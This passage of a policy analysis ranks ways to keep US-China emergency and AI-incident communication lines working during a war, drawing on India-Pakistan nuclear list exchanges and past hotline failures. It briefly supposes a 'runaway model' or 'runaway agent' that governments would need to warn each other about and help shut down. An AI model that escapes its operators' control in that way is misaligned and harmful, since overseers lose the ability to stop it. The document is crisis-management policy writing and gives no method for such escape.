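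**Written message formats** seem to offer the most benefit for the effort. They protect the working line because a short form is easier to translate and check than a conversation, and it leaves the official who receives it with less to decide. Karson and Koh suggest starting from existing models, such as the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents.

India and Pakistan have the best example of a fixed exchange between enemies. Under an agreement signed in 1988, each tells the other every January 1 where its nuclear facilities are, so that neither attacks the other's. Because the date is fixed, neither government has to decide each year whether to talk. Diplomats hand over the two lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The 2026 exchange was the 35th in a row, according to *India and Pakistan Exchange Lists of Nuclear Assets*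 (Husain, 2026), and it came less than eight months after the two countries fought in May 2025.

However, no exchange was due during the fighting, and a warning about a runaway model can't be held until the next one in January. The United States and China could copy the annual exchange by swapping a list of AI emergency contacts on a fixed date each year, which would at least keep the phone numbers current.

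**Named contacts** also protect the working line. They would help the AI incident channel most because it has no publicly known staff. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue with appointed representatives and subgroups of technical officials, company staff and cybersecurity specialists. The meetings would probably stop in Stage 1, but the participants would still know whom to call.

A named contact is of limited use if that person has no authority. David Sedney, who negotiated the 2008 agreement on the military hotline, told Fortune that when anything sensitive came up, Chinese staff promised to check with their leaders and call back, and then "Nothing would happen." The two governments could agree now that specialists on the AI line may acknowledge a warning and answer technical questions without further approval. Washington would lose nothing by proposing this, even if Beijing refused.

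Experts disagree about how often to use such a line. Karson and Koh want regular exchanges so that both sides stay practised in using it. Chen (2023), in *A Crisis in Communication*, would reserve it for true emergencies and argues that it needs a foundation of trust. Sedney's experience supports some of Chen's doubt. Chinese staff answered American test calls and thanked callers for holiday greetings, yet the line failed when it was needed. A drill in which both sides had to answer questions about an invented AI incident would test the line much better than a greeting does.

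**Licences drafted in advance** protect legal cover, the first thing that conferences and joint papers would lose. The US Treasury could write a general licence for AI safety work, similar to its rule for conferences with Cubans, and publish it on the same day as any new sanctions. American lawyers would then have less reason for alarm. But Chinese participants would still face their own secrecy law, and the joint work would end once either side lost its legal cover.

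**Agreed third-country venues** would protect travel by helping Americans who fear detention in China, and they might save a few weeks of argument over where to meet. But most of the channels would lose something else they need first. Leaders who want to meet can also find a place quickly, as Zhou and Kosygin did at an airport.

**Money set aside** would do the least to keep a channel open, because in every row of the table some other support fails before money does. A small fund held outside both countries could still be worth having, because once the fighting stopped it could pay for a first meeting while larger donors waited for legal advice.

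None of these preparations protects permission very well, though permission fails first in seven of the 11 rows. The obvious remedy would be for both governments to promise not to suspend their emergency lines in protest, and the memorandum on crisis communication that their militaries are negotiating would be a good place to do so. Beijing might not want to give up the leverage it gets from suspending them. In 2023 Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, accused it of opening and closing such lines to show pleasure or displeasure. Either government could also break the promise, but if the promise were public, going silent would be a little more embarrassing.

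### Lines that survive but carry nothing useful

A sceptic could accept the ranking and still ask why it matters which channels last. The channels near the bottom of the table last partly because they require so little of either government. Readers can't put questions to a published paper, and a leader can keep the Lima promise without contacting the other government.

Emergency lines have a similar problem. Sedney's account suggests that a line could pass every daily test and still be useless in a war. Fortune also reports that Chinese leaders suspect Americans of using hotlines to escape the consequences of a provocation. A Chinese officer who shares this suspicion might answer only to deliver a threat.

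Some messages can be useful even between people who distrust each other completely. They can agree on a time to stop firing, for example, because each side can see whether the other has stopped. On the fourth day of the fighting in May 2025, senior Indian and Pakistani officers agreed on a ceasefire by phone. Each side accused the other of violations within hours, but the ceasefire largely held. In 1969, Zhou and Kosygin's airport meeting led to border negotiations the following month. Nobody can know whether a conversation in March would have prevented the clash in August, but refusing the call didn't make the border safer.

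The same kind of message could work for AI. As in the Xiamen example, a surviving line could carry technical facts that the other side can check, and help shut down a runaway agent without settling who launched it.

The sceptic's argument is stronger for Stage 2, when few officers would believe a call about an accident. From then on, a surviving line would probably be more useful for ending the war than for managing any particular danger from AI.
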